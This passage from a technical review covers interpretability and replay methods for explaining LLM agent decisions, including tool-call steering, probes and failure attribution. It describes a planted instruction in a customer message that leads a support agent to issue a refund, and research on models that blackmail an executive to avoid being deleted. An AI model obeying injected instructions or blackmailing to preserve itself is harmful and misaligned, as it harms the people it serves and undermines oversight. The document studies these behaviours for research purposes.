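| Added to "answer" | Greedy choice | Probability of "answer" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | search | 0.38 |
| 0.4 | search | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | answer | 0.52 |

Under greedy decoding, the patch of 0.4 does not change the text, although it closes four fifths of the gap between the two options. Under sampling, the same patch raises the probability of "answer" by ten percentage points. If the random noise is held fixed, as in the Gumbel-max construction, the patch would change the choice in about one run in ten, always from "search" to "answer".

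Two patches that each add 0.3 to the difference between the two logits would have no visible effect separately but would flip the greedy choice together. An analyst who tested each patch separately and compared only the written text would miss both. The logit difference is a better measure because it shows each patch's contribution.

The patch of 0.6 flips the greedy choice, so one run writes a query and receives search results while the other answers directly. Later differences between their activations come partly from the patch and partly from the different text. The analyst can remove the effect of the text by keeping the original tokens and search results in place and measuring how the patch changes the probability of later tokens. This holds the selection fixed, so it omits any effect the patch has through changing the text. Letting the patched run write its own text includes those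 effects, but the analyst can then compare only the outcomes of the two runs.

### Whether to call a tool

Some models begin every tool call with a special marker token, so whether they call a tool depends on whether that marker is the most likely first token. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice, mainly in Qwen3-8B, using 500 pairs of coding prompts that differ only in one verb. The model called a file-writing tool when the prompt used a verb like "write" and replied in text when it used a verb like "discuss".

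The researchers patched the activation at layer 24 and the last prompt position from each "write" run into the matching "discuss" run, and this produced a tool call on all 200 held-out pairs. They then averaged the difference between the two activations over the 300 other pairs to get a single "tool-call vector". They added this vector to the activation in runs without a call and subtracted it in runs with one.

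| Prompts | Calls started by adding | Calls stopped by subtracting |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out coding pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Web search, database and email requests | 100% | 100% |
| Telecom conversations from τ²-Bench | 70.0% | 36.7% |
| Requests without an action verb | – | 93.1% |

The second row uses a vector rescaled for each kind of request. The τ²-Bench conversations are the most realistic test, with 16 to 43 tools and thousands of tokens of history. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5% of those decisions, so the direction matters. Subtracting the tool-call vector in the τ²-Bench conversations lowered the marker's logit by 5.55 on average, yet nearly two thirds of the calls remained because, as in the example with "search" and "answer", a decision changes only when another token's logit exceeds the marker's.

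Much of the tendency to call a tool comes from the scaffold. The average probability of a call was 0.85 with a neutral verb such as "handle" and 0.004 with verbs like "discuss". Both probabilities were close to 0 when the part of the prompt that shows the format of a call was removed, and close to 1 when only that part was kept. Gong and colleagues conclude that calling a tool is the default, which verbs like "discuss" suppress and verbs like "write" mostly leave in place. To test this, they switched off five internal features, out of 655,360, that appeared to suppress calls, and the call rate on "discuss"-type prompts rose from 3.0% to 25.5%.

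The effect of a verb also depends on which tool is available. "Review" led to a tool call in 4% of cases when the model could only write files, and in 100% when it had a tool for submitting reviews.

A single vector controls the decision, but many components produce that vector. A search for a small circuit found 18 components whose patched outputs restored the full preference for making a tool call. Random sets of 18 components restored 98% of it, so many other sets work almost as well. Replacing the outputs of the 18 components found by the search, in a run that made a call, removed only about 60% of the preference.

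The 100% figures come from clear cases, because Gong and colleagues kept only pairs in which the verb had changed the decision. The method worked less well on some of the six other models they tested. In Granite-3.3-8B, the vector changed an average of 43% of decisions on web search, database and email requests. The study covers only whether a model starts a call, not whether it picks a suitable tool, writes valid arguments or completes the task.

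### Which tool to call

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, used a similar method to change which tool a model chose. For each tool, they averaged the model's activations at the end of two or three example requests. They then added a scaled difference between two tools' averages to the activations on a new request, which pushed the model from one tool towards the other. With a list of 15 invented tools, the models produced the target tool's full name for 56% to 78% of the 210 possible switches, across eight models. As the scale increased, the activations moved smoothly towards the target, but the written call switched at a single point.

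The main experiment changed the last layer at the last prompt position, which affects only the first token the model writes. The model computes every later token from the unedited prompt and the text so far. Four of the invented tools, including one for weather and one for news, had names starting with "get". Pushing a weather request towards the news tool made the model write "get", which it would have written anyway, and it then completed the name of the weather tool. This limit ruled out 45 of the 210 switches, and nearly all of the other 165 succeeded in the three strongest models.

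Wu and colleagues removed the part of the push that raises the scores of the tool names. In the middle layers of the three models they examined, 92% to 100% of the switches still occurred, but at the last layer at most two of the 210 did. The push at the last layer therefore does little more than raise the score of a word. The middle layers evidently carry some information about the choice of tool before that choice becomes a preference for a particular word.

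After a successful switch, some models also changed the arguments to suit the new tool. But they did much the same when the researchers wrote the new tool's name into the output without changing any activations, so the name alone can account for the new arguments. Writing in the changed text without patching is a useful control for any patch whose effects extend past the first changed token.

### Reading a decision in advance

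A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from a network's activations. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes to predict, before each step of an agent's run, whether the step requires a tool and how risky the next tool action is. They first passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses them as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features are easier to inspect than raw activations. The table compares the accuracy of these probes with that of probes trained on the raw activations.

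| Prediction | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool needed, sparse features | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Tool needed, raw activations | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| Risk level, sparse features | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Risk level, raw activations | 94.0% | 96.3% |

The risk results look better than they are, because most tool actions in the data are low-risk. Always predicting "low" would have scored 88.8% and 86.7% on the data used for the sparse-feature probes. But the probes detected about 70% of the high-risk actions, which that baseline would miss.

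Tatsat and Shater keep the sparse features, although they are less accurate, because an auditor can see which ones triggered a warning. For GPT-OSS, setting the ten most important features to zero flipped the tool-need prediction on four of ten test steps. For Gemma, removing 200 features flipped only one of ten. As Tatsat and Shater state, these tests do not show that the features cause the model to call a tool, because they changed the probe's prediction without rerunning the model.

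The probes were also trained on labels for whether each step needed a tool, not whether the model called one. In a replay of recorded tasks, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool in 34.2% of the steps that needed one. The probe flagged about 75% of these failures, close to the 74% it recognises among all tool-requiring steps. It therefore seems to detect that a step needs a tool, whether or not the model is about to use one. The probe is useful for catching missed calls but does little to explain why the model missed them.

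Wu and colleagues ran a control that suggests the same caution. A separate text encoder given only the user's request identified the required tool about as well as the model's activations did. A probe's success may therefore reflect the meaning of the request rather than a decision in progress.

Intervening on the model gives stronger evidence. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) shifted the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B along a direction found by a probe of the model's action, which corrected some unnecessary calls and some missing ones. The test covered only cases where the original decision was wrong, so it does not show how many correct decisions the same shift would reverse.

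### Hallucinated web elements

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) applied these methods to an agent that ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used live websites. At each step, the agent had to choose from a list of actions available on the page. It invented 32.6% of its 2,071 actions instead, often trying to use a search box that did not exist.

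A probe predicted these hallucinations before the model had written anything, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.80. Pushing the activations along a probe's direction, just as the model began to name the page element, turned 85% of hallucinated actions into valid ones but also turned 7% of valid actions into hallucinations. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 41 hallucinations. An action counts as "valid" if it appears on the list, whether or not it helps with the task.

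The direction depended on the prompt's layout. When the researchers presented the actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON format, the share of corrected hallucinations fell to 58%.

Finding the responsible components was harder. The best of the many combinations tested strengthened all the attention heads in layer 22 and weakened the feed-forward parts of layers 22 to 24. It corrected 8.9% of hallucinations and spoiled 2.4% of valid actions. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the computation is spread across many components. The contrast with the 85% resembles Gong and colleagues' result, in which one vector controlled a decision that no small, unique circuit produced.

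The relevant part of the input also varied from case to case. Scrambling the activations for the list of actions should disrupt a choice that depends on the list. But in half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element before and could recover the element's name from its history. These choices were also overdetermined, so scrambling the list's activations alone showed little.

### Interactions that single-site patching misses

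Most patching experiments change one site at a time, so they can miss the interactions between components that Kadu and colleagues warn about. Suppose component B copies component A, and both normally output 0. The model's output might equal A + B, or it might also include an interaction, A × (B − A). Patching either component alone can't distinguish these explanations, because the interaction term is 0 in both cases.

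| Intervention | A | B | A + B | With the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 and let B recompute | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Set B to 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Set A to 1 and hold B at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 and B to 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The explanations agree on the first three rows, the only ones single-site patching can reach. Trying other values would not tell them apart, because whenever only A changes, B equals A, and whenever only B changes, A is 0, so the interaction is always zero.

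Kadu and colleagues calculate how much evidence is lost this way. A cubic formula in two variables has ten coefficients. If each site's output is a linear function of the ones before it, single-site patching can determine only seven independent combinations of them, which leaves 30.0% undetermined. With five sites, it determines 16 of 56 and leaves 71.4% undetermined. If the sites are instead linked by an idealised softmax, no polynomial interaction is completely invisible to single-site patching.

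Real networks are noisier than these idealised links. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, single-site patching could in principle detect every cubic interaction, but often only weakly. Kadu and colleagues predicted from each pair of sites which interaction would be hardest to detect. In 171 of the runs, that interaction's mean square was more than ten times as large when they patched both sites as when they patched one. Random interactions sometimes had ratios nearly as high, but in 180 runs the predicted interaction had a higher ratio than at least 95% of them. The researchers designed this analysis after collecting the data. It shows how detectable an interaction would be, but not whether the networks contain one.

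To measure an interaction directly, they propose a test with four outputs:

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

Here Y is the model's output, u and v are replacement values for A and B, and 0 stands for a site's normal value. If B's effect does not depend on A, T is zero. In the example, with u = 1 and v = 2, the plain sum gives 3 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 0, while the version with the interaction gives 4 − 0 − 2 + 0 = 2. The test requires two measurements that single-site patching omits, one with both sites replaced and one with A replaced while B is held at its normal value.

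This test produced the 2.62% reported earlier for one link in GPT-2 small, so the two components' effects were nearly additive. That figure is an average over many replacement values, and in a typical run the largest single deviation was 17.4% of the usual effect. A repeat on 24 new prompts met both limits the researchers had set in advance for a small interaction. A planned comparison with unrelated components failed because most of their interactions were too small to separate from numerical noise, so Kadu and colleagues still call the whole result exploratory. The test fixed B's output, so it does not measure how A changes what B produces.

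Interactions may be larger in the circuits behind tool calls, where Gong and colleagues found many components that could substitute for one another. No one has yet reported a four-point test on these circuits.

### Self-repair

The backup heads described earlier are an example of self-repair, in which other parts of a network make up for an ablated one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when models recalled facts, ablating one attention layer led another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage backups.

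*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for individual attention heads by comparing how much a head adds directly to the logit of the correct word with how far that logit falls when the head is ablated. If a head adds 1.0 and the logit falls by 0.4, the rest of the network has made up 0.6. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was imperfect.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that compensating components are already at work in the intact model, rather than switching on after damage as the word "repair" suggests. Suppose one component adds 1.0 to the margin of the right answer over the wrong one, and a second responds by subtracting 0.4. Ablating the first removes both contributions, so the margin falls by only 0.6, even though the first component's direct contribution was 1.0 and no backup has switched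 on.

A single ablation cannot distinguish this from a backup that switches on, so Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal by degrees. They gave four models true and false statements that differed in one fact, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for more than half of the verdict. They then moved these neurons' signal from its normal value (λ = 1) through a neutral midpoint (λ = 0) to its value for the opposite statement (λ = −1). If a component works as a standing counterweight, its contribution should follow a straight line:

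contribution = own part + γλ

A component with a negative γ opposes the signal, and one with a positive γ passes it on. Of the 81 downstream components the researchers tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three values of λ also predicted the results at intermediate values well, which would not happen if a backup switched on suddenly. Outside this range the response levelled off. The researchers chose components linked to words for truth and falsehood, so the share of counterweights may be different elsewhere. Seven of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 circuit also followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

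This is good evidence for gradual compensation on these tasks. It would make self-repair quite different from pre-emption at a selection step, where a runner-up contributes nothing until the winner is removed. In both cases, the result of an ablation still depends on what else is available. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this by first removing a known circuit and then looking for components that have become important, much as Mueller suggested for hidden backups.

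### Before and after the decision

Suppose an agent calls the wrong tool at its fifth step because a search at the second step returned a misleading note. Patching the fifth step, with the text up to that point held fixed, can show that the model relied on the note, and often which layers carried the information. It cannot show why the search returned the note, because that depended on the query the model wrote at the second step, the search engine and the contents of its index, none of which are part of the fifth step's forward pass. An analyst could patch the second step as well, but that would explain only the query, not the search result.

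Patching is just as limited in the other direction. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create matching pairs of runs by removing the agent's chosen action from the list and letting the agent continue. Only 38% of these changes produced a hallucination at that step. At the next step, the two runs chose the same action in just 28% of pairs, and the similarity of their pages, measured by shared words, had fallen from 1 to 0.52. Swapping activations between the runs was therefore no longer meaningful. To learn what a different action would have led to, an analyst has to rerun the agent from that step and compare the outcomes.

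## Re-running an agent from a changed step

A replay restores a recorded run to an earlier step, changes something there and lets the agent continue. It can trace effects that pass through a search engine or a database, which activation patching cannot do. But the new run may differ from the old one by chance, so the main difficulty is separating the effect of the change from random variation between runs.

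### A run as a causal model

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, writes an agent's run as

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y].

Here s₀ is the starting state, aₖ is the action at step k, oₖ is the tool's result, and y is a score for the outcome. Each action depends on everything before it and on a random draw. An intervention changes one of these variables, and everything after it is regenerated given that change.

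Shah's example is a customer-support agent. A customer's message contains a planted instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The software offers five interventions, which would apply to this run as follows:

| Intervention | What it does at step k | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `do_resample` | Draws the action again from the same model | Let the agent decide about the refund again |
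| `do_action` | Forces a chosen action | Make it refuse |
| `do_observation` | Replaces a tool's result | Return an order that is too old for a refund |
| `do_context` | Edits the message history | Delete the planted instruction |
| `do_policy` | Switches to another model from this step on | Let a stronger model finish |

Because the agent samples its actions, an analyst has to repeat each intervention many times and compare the shares of good and bad outcomes. Shah bases attributions on resampling, which changes only the sampled action and so measures how much the outcome still depended on what the agent happened to do at that step.

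### Why harmless early steps look responsible

To score step k, the software keeps the earlier steps as recorded, draws step k again and lets the agent run to the end. The later steps are then new draws as well. Suppose the support agent agrees to the refund in 40% of draws, whatever happened during the lookup, and always carries out its decision:

| Step drawn again | Runs that end in a refund | Apparent effect |
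|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 40% | 0.6 |
| 2. Decide to refund | 40% | 0.6 |
| 3. Issue the refund | 100% | 0 |
| 4. Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

The lookup appears as important as the decision only because repeating the lookup gives the agent another chance to decide. Shah therefore selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, and calls it the point of commitment. Here, that step is the decision. The rule also gave the right answer in an artificial three-step model whose middle step determined the outcome.

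The point of commitment is the last chance to avoid the failure, which may not be the step where the mistake happened. Suppose an agent misreads a policy at step 2 and reviews its work at step 9, where it would notice the error in 30% of draws. If the recorded review missed it, the rule selects step 9. The selected step also depends on how many continuations the analyst runs. A step with a 5% chance of avoiding the failure will usually be statistically insignificant after 20 continuations and significant after 200, so the point of commitment can move later as the sample grows.

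### Failures that need two steps

Scoring one step at a time also goes wrong when a failure requires two mistakes. Suppose the outcome is bad only if both of two steps fail, as they did in the recorded run, and each fails with probability 0.3 when drawn again. Let v(S) be the probability of a bad outcome when the steps in S keep their recorded actions and the others are drawn again:

- v(neither) = 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09
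- v(first only) = v(second only) = 0.3
- v(both) = 1

Keeping both recorded actions raises the probability of failure from 0.09 to 1, a total of 0.91. A step adds 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21 if it comes first in the order and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is

(0.21 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.455.

The two values add up to 0.91. If the analyst redraws each step while holding the other at its recorded failure, each effect is 0.7, and the sum of 1.4 exceeds the total. Shah's single-step method gives an even larger sum of 1.61, because redrawing the first step also redraws the second, which raises the first step's effect to 0.91.

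Shah estimates Shapley values from random orders of the steps, pairing each order with its reverse to reduce variation. The software measures v(S) again each time a combination recurs, because reusing a stored value would make the estimates look more certain than they are. In a test with these probabilities and a third, irrelevant step, the estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, and they summed to 0.909.

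This confirms the arithmetic on an artificial model, but with a real agent, computing v(S) may require forcing a recorded late action into a run whose earlier steps went differently. For example, the agent might have to issue a refund for an order it never looked up. Such runs resemble the unrealistic mixtures of real and baseline values that Ward and colleagues criticise in ordinary Shapley explanations.

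### Chance recovery and the placebo replay

A failed agent sometimes succeeds when it simply tries again. If an analyst replaces an action and the new run succeeds, the replacement may have contributed nothing. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, a benchmark of AI-written repairs, control for this with a placebo replay, which restores the same step, repeats the agent's original action and lets the agent continue with new random draws. The effect of replacing action aₜ with a′ is then

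effect = (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, aₜ),

where Yⱼ is 1 if continuation j succeeds and 0 otherwise. Canale and Soulis use k = 5 continuations for each term. Both terms include the effect of restarting the agent and its chance of recovering unaided, so these cancel on average.

When the agents repeated their own actions from a randomly chosen step of a failed run, they succeeded 27.7% of the time. Subtracting the placebo reduced this to −0.6 percentage points, close to the correct value of zero. The chance of recovery also varies from step to step, as illustrated by three proposed repairs of a run in which the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries.

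| Proposed repair | Successes with repair | Successes with placebo | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 34: look up another order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 points |
| Step 42: refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 points |
| Step 43: send a corrected email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |

The agent's own action at step 42 led to success as often as a useful repair did at step 34, so the placebo has to start from the same step as the repair. Five continuations give only a rough estimate for any one repair. If the true success rate were 50% with and without the repair, the measured difference would have a standard error of 32 percentage points. Averages over many failed runs are more reliable.

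A placebo also removes the problem with early steps. Drawing step k again measures the chance of success just before that step, while a placebo replay, which keeps the original action, measures it just after. The difference between the two is the effect of step k alone. In the refund example, the chance of a good outcome is 60% before and after the lookup and falls to 0 at the decision, so the whole drop is attributed to the decision.

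Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured these drops in failed runs of coding agents. With V(hₜ) as the probability of success from the history after step t, the drop at step t is

Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ).

In a failed run, the drops add up to the agent's initial chance of success, because the intermediate values of V cancel and the last is 0. A negative drop marks a partial recovery. In the example with two necessary mistakes, the chance of success falls from 0.91 to 0.7 and then to 0, so the drops are 0.21 and 0.7. These are the contributions for the order in which the steps occurred, while Shapley values average over both orders. The first mistake gets less blame because the agent could still have avoided failure at the second step.

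Measuring a whole curve takes many continuations. Shen and colleagues ran eight continuations from checkpoints five or ten steps apart, then searched between checkpoints where the success rate fell sharply. For the first of their two agents, this took an average of 331 continuations per failed run. They also identified a point of no return, after which the upper confidence limit on the chance of success stays below 15%.

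### Repairs scored without a placebo

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, use a more lenient rule. A language model proposes K small corrections to a step, and the step counts as responsible if any of them turns the failure into a success:

score = 1 if at least one of the K repairs works, and 0 otherwise.

This rule has no control for chance recovery. Suppose a continuation succeeds 10% of the time regardless of the repair. With K = 5, the probability that at least one useless repair appears to work is

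1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41.

With three useless repairs per step (K = 3, as in the main experiments), the chance of blaming a given step is 27%. If the method tests ten steps this way, the chance of blaming at least one is 96%. Averaging over the repairs and subtracting a placebo's score would give an expected score of zero in every case.

These percentages illustrate the rule and do not estimate CausalFlow's error rate, because in many of its tests the agent does not continue after the changed step. For programming tasks, the software runs the repaired code. For arithmetic, web questions and medical browsing, a language model predicts whether the repaired run would have succeeded, so those results are weaker evidence about causes than a real replay would be.

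The model that writes the repairs also receives the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. When Bonagiri and colleagues removed the answer, the success rate per repair fell from 63% to 41% on difficult web questions and from 65% to 59% on medical browsing. It barely changed on arithmetic and rose on programming. Some repairs on web questions therefore probably worked because they pointed towards the correct answer, whether or not the original step had caused the failure.

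Overall, CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). Bonagiri and colleagues report that 68% to 84% of the blamed steps were correct, depending on the task. Their formal definition counts a blamed step as correct if at least one repair works, but that is also the condition for blaming it, so every blamed step would count as correct. The reported figures must therefore depend on some further check that the definition omits.

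*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a large study of reruns, shows how unstable outcomes can be. The study collected 536 failures from three multi-agent systems given 200 web tasks, then compared ways of repairing them. The first three methods in the table restarted the whole task up to three times, and the others replayed the run once from a chosen step.

| Method | Failures repaired |
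|---|---|
| Rerun without guidance | 6.9% |
| Rerun after the system reflects on its failed answer | 4.3% |
| Rerun with advice from a critic agent | 3.7% |
| Replay from the last step | 1.3% |
| Replay from a random step | 3.7% |
| Replay from a suspicious step, with advice about the symptom | 20.1% |

Reflection and criticism did worse than trying again without feedback, so their successes are no evidence that the feedback addressed the original failure. Luan and colleagues also reran 54 successful runs three times each. More than half of these reruns failed, and 39 of the 54 runs had at least one failed rerun. A single rerun with a different outcome is therefore weak evidence that the changed step made the difference, whether the rerun succeeded or failed.

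A rerun can produce an accepted answer without fixing the original problem. In one task, the agent had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. Neither the original run nor the reruns found the weather records. In the rerun without guidance, the agent still gave the correct answer, 30%, but acknowledged that it had relied on general historical patterns.

The 20.1% rate for suspicious steps is far above the rate for random steps, so chance recovery is unlikely to explain most of it. But the method changed both the starting step and the advice. Replaying from a random step with the same advice would show how much the choice of step contributed.

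### Keeping the random draws

Averaging over many replays shows how the agent usually behaves. An analyst may instead want to know what would have happened in one particular run if a single thing had been different and the random noise had been the same. The Gumbel-max trick described earlier lets the analyst keep the noise fixed, because it separates the noise from the model's probabilities.

Suppose an agent chooses between "search", with probability 0.6, and "answer", with probability 0.4, and the recorded noise values are 0.2 and 0.9. The analyst edits an earlier tool result, which changes the probabilities, but reuses the noise:

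| Probabilities | Sum for "search" | Sum for "answer" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.40 (original) | −0.31 | −0.02 | answer |
| 0.65 and 0.35 | −0.23 | −0.15 | answer |
| 0.80 and 0.20 | −0.02 | −0.71 | search |

Each sum is the logarithm of the probability plus the noise. The small change doesn't alter the choice, and the larger one reverses it. With fresh noise, two draws from the original probabilities would differ 48% of the time even without an edit. Reusing the noise removes this variation, so a difference between the runs comes from the edit.

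If nobody recorded the noise, an analyst can still sample plausible values for it. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) sampled noise values that would have made the original model choose every recorded token, then applied them to an edited model. They used this to see how a given sentence would have read after the edit, and found unintended side effects, such as interventions aimed at gender also changing unrelated completions. Sampling new sentences from the edited model would have mixed such changes with ordinary random variation.

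When the noise can be recorded, its individual values need not be stored. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* saves the state of the random number generator and regenerates the values when needed. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which generates altered versions of student writing, adds a setting for how strongly the old noise influences the new text.

Once two long agent runs have diverged, their token positions no longer line up, so sharing noise by position does not give comparable decisions the same noise. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) instead assigns each noise vector a key computed from the run so far. It proves that a run generated this way has exactly the right probabilities if no key occurs twice, and that if keys can repeat, the error is at most the probability of a repeat. The proofs assume deterministic tools.

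Shah leaves shared noise for later work because decisions are hard to match across diverging runs. Shared noise also requires the model's logits and control over its sampler, so it is easiest with a model that the analyst runs locally. The result still depends on the choice of the Gumbel mechanism.

### Restoring the agent and its surroundings

All these comparisons assume that the replay starts from the state the agent originally faced, but the model can break this assumption. Even at temperature 0, where the model picks the most likely token every time, hosted models can give different outputs for the same input. The server rounds the results of its calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the order can depend on how many requests the server processes together. If two tokens are almost tied, a small rounding difference can change which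 one the model picks, and then everything that follows.

Shah therefore reports how often the model repeats its recorded actions, instead of assuming it will. A local model that processed one request at a time with a fixed random seed reproduced its runs exactly.

Luan and colleagues' software, SymTrace, records every request to a model or tool together with the response, so it can replay the part of a run before the change without calling the model again. During a replay, it restarts the system, checks that each new request matches the recorded one, and returns the recorded response. From the chosen step onwards, the models and tools respond live. At temperature 0, the same failure recurred in 80.8% of these replays, compared with 68.0% of complete reruns.

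The remaining variation arises after the restored steps. In 71% of cases SymTrace reused only two or three steps, and its advantage over a rerun was about 10 points. When it reused nine or more, the advantage was about 26 points. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, which adds some error. Reviewers checked 72 of these judgements, agreed with 64, disagreed with five and were uncertain about three.

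Returning recorded responses restores the agent's context, but not the state of the outside world. In one replay, a Wikipedia request that had originally succeeded returned a rate-limit error. If the original run refunded an order, the refund is still in the shop's database when the replay begins, and the new run may issue a second one. Emails sent in the original run can't be unsent either. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools for this reason, and real tools with lasting effects are outside the method's scope. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, a survey by Liu and Li (2026), ranks replay as the strongest kind of evidence about a step's contribution, but notes that it may need environment snapshots and random seeds that the message history does not contain.

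A sandbox (an isolated copy of the environment) solves much of this. Canale and Soulis built a simulated online shop and, before intervening, check that each recorded action returns exactly the same text. Shen and colleagues run their agents in software containers, repeat the recorded commands, and compare both the output and the changed files after every step. They restored 70 of 94 runs (74%) and dropped the others, which printed values that vary from run to run.

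Dropping runs keeps the comparison clean but makes the sample less representative, because failures that involve timing or changing data are the most likely to be dropped. Agents that operate a graphical interface often face this problem. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) reports that replayed clicks can fall out of sync with the screen when an interface responds at a different speed. It retries each restoration up to three times and excludes cases that still fail.

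Averaging over more replays reduces errors that vary in both directions, but not errors that every replay shares. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) deliberately replaced some tool outputs with outputs from other reruns while training a coding agent. The agent's performance declined gradually, and using two comparison runs instead of one recovered about half a percentage point. But if a restored environment always lacks a file that the original contained, every continuation has the same bias, and averaging does not remove it.

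### Resampling a model's reasoning

Replay can also start in the middle of the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a scenario in which an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that an executive is about to delete it and that the same executive is having an affair. Models sometimes blackmail the executive, and their reasoning often includes sentences about their own survival. The researchers took 20 such pieces of reasoning from each of four models and generated 100 continuations from every sentence.

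One measure of a sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of outcomes when the sentence stays and the distribution when the model replaces it with one that has a different meaning. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. The model samples new continuations in both cases, so keeping the sentence serves as a placebo.

By this measure, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important. One reason is that a model may restate a removed idea a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore measure resilience, the number of times they must remove an idea before it stays away:

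1. Resample the reasoning from the sentence onwards.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the original.
3. If it is similar enough, resample from there and add one to the count.
4. Stop when no similar sentence appears.

Statements about self-preservation were the easiest to remove and disappeared after about one to four rounds. The researchers compared the original outcomes with those of continuations in which the idea never returned. For self-preservation, the divergence was only about 0.001 to 0.003. For scale, a change in the blackmail rate from 50% to 53% would be a divergence of about 0.002. Sentences that formed a plan had larger effects.

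The result for plans is partly a product of how the effect is measured. The measure counts only continuations in which no similar plan appears later, and a model that never again mentions threatening the executive is unlikely to blackmail him. This selects runs by what happened later, which is different from intervening at one step. The small effect of self-preservation sentences is more informative, because the same selection would tend to exaggerate any link with the outcome. Macar and colleagues present it as suggestive evidence that these sentences do not drive the decision, but they do not rule out a motive that influences the model without appearing in its text.

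The team also compared two ways of changing the reasoning. In one, they inserted a sentence that expressed, for example, doubt or an ethical concern, which they either wrote themselves or took from another piece of reasoning. In the other, they had the model resample the next sentence many times and chose a version with the desired meaning. The inserted sentences had little effect on average, while the resampled ones sometimes eliminated blackmail.

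| Immediate response in the blackmail scenario | Handwritten sentence | Resampled sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 24.5% | 11.4% |
| Acknowledged without a change of plan | 10.7% | 21.1% |
| Followed by a change of plan | 64.7% | 67.4% |

The model ignored handwritten sentences about twice as often as resampled ones, though both kinds led to a new plan at similar rates. An analyst who tests only handwritten edits could wrongly conclude that the reasoning has little influence on the action. But part of the difference may come from how specific the sentences are, since a handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" is vaguer than a resampled sentence that fits the surrounding argument. The same caution applies to `do_action` in an agent, where a forced action may be one the model would never have taken in that situation.

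Another experiment suggests that some outcomes have no single decisive sentence. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer and selected 40 pieces of reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning, and let the model continue. The more sentences they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. In such cases, a list of small drops describes the run better than a rule that selects one step.

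### Deleting documents from an agent's search

A document can help a search agent without containing the answer. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives the example of a question about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. One passage names the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The agent needs her name for its next search, which finds the party. A test that gives a model each passage separately would score the one naming Lingle as useless.

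To find out how common such documents are, the researchers recorded an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B as it answered 1,000 questions, using up to four searches per question. They deleted one document at a time from the ten that the agent saw after a search, then let the agent continue at temperature 0. They did not replace the deleted document, so the selection was held fixed at that step but re-run in every later search. They made 23,322 deletions in total.

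The researchers compared two scores for each document:

- **Static usefulness** is how much the document improves the answer of a model that reads only that document and the question.
- **Causal usefulness** combines three effects of deleting the document, on the quality of the answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns. The program rescales each to run from 0 to 1 and adds them. A deletion without any effect scores 1.4.

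The rank correlation between the two scores was −0.026, so they were almost unrelated. The researchers call a document "bridge evidence" if its static usefulness is zero or less and its causal usefulness is above 1.4. This definition fit 35.7% of the documents, which they describe as causally load-bearing.

That percentage adds almost nothing to the correlation. Only 3.30% of documents had positive static usefulness, and 36.85% scored above 1.4 on causal usefulness. If the two scores were completely independent, the expected share of bridge documents would be

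(1 − 0.0330) × 0.3685 = 35.6%.

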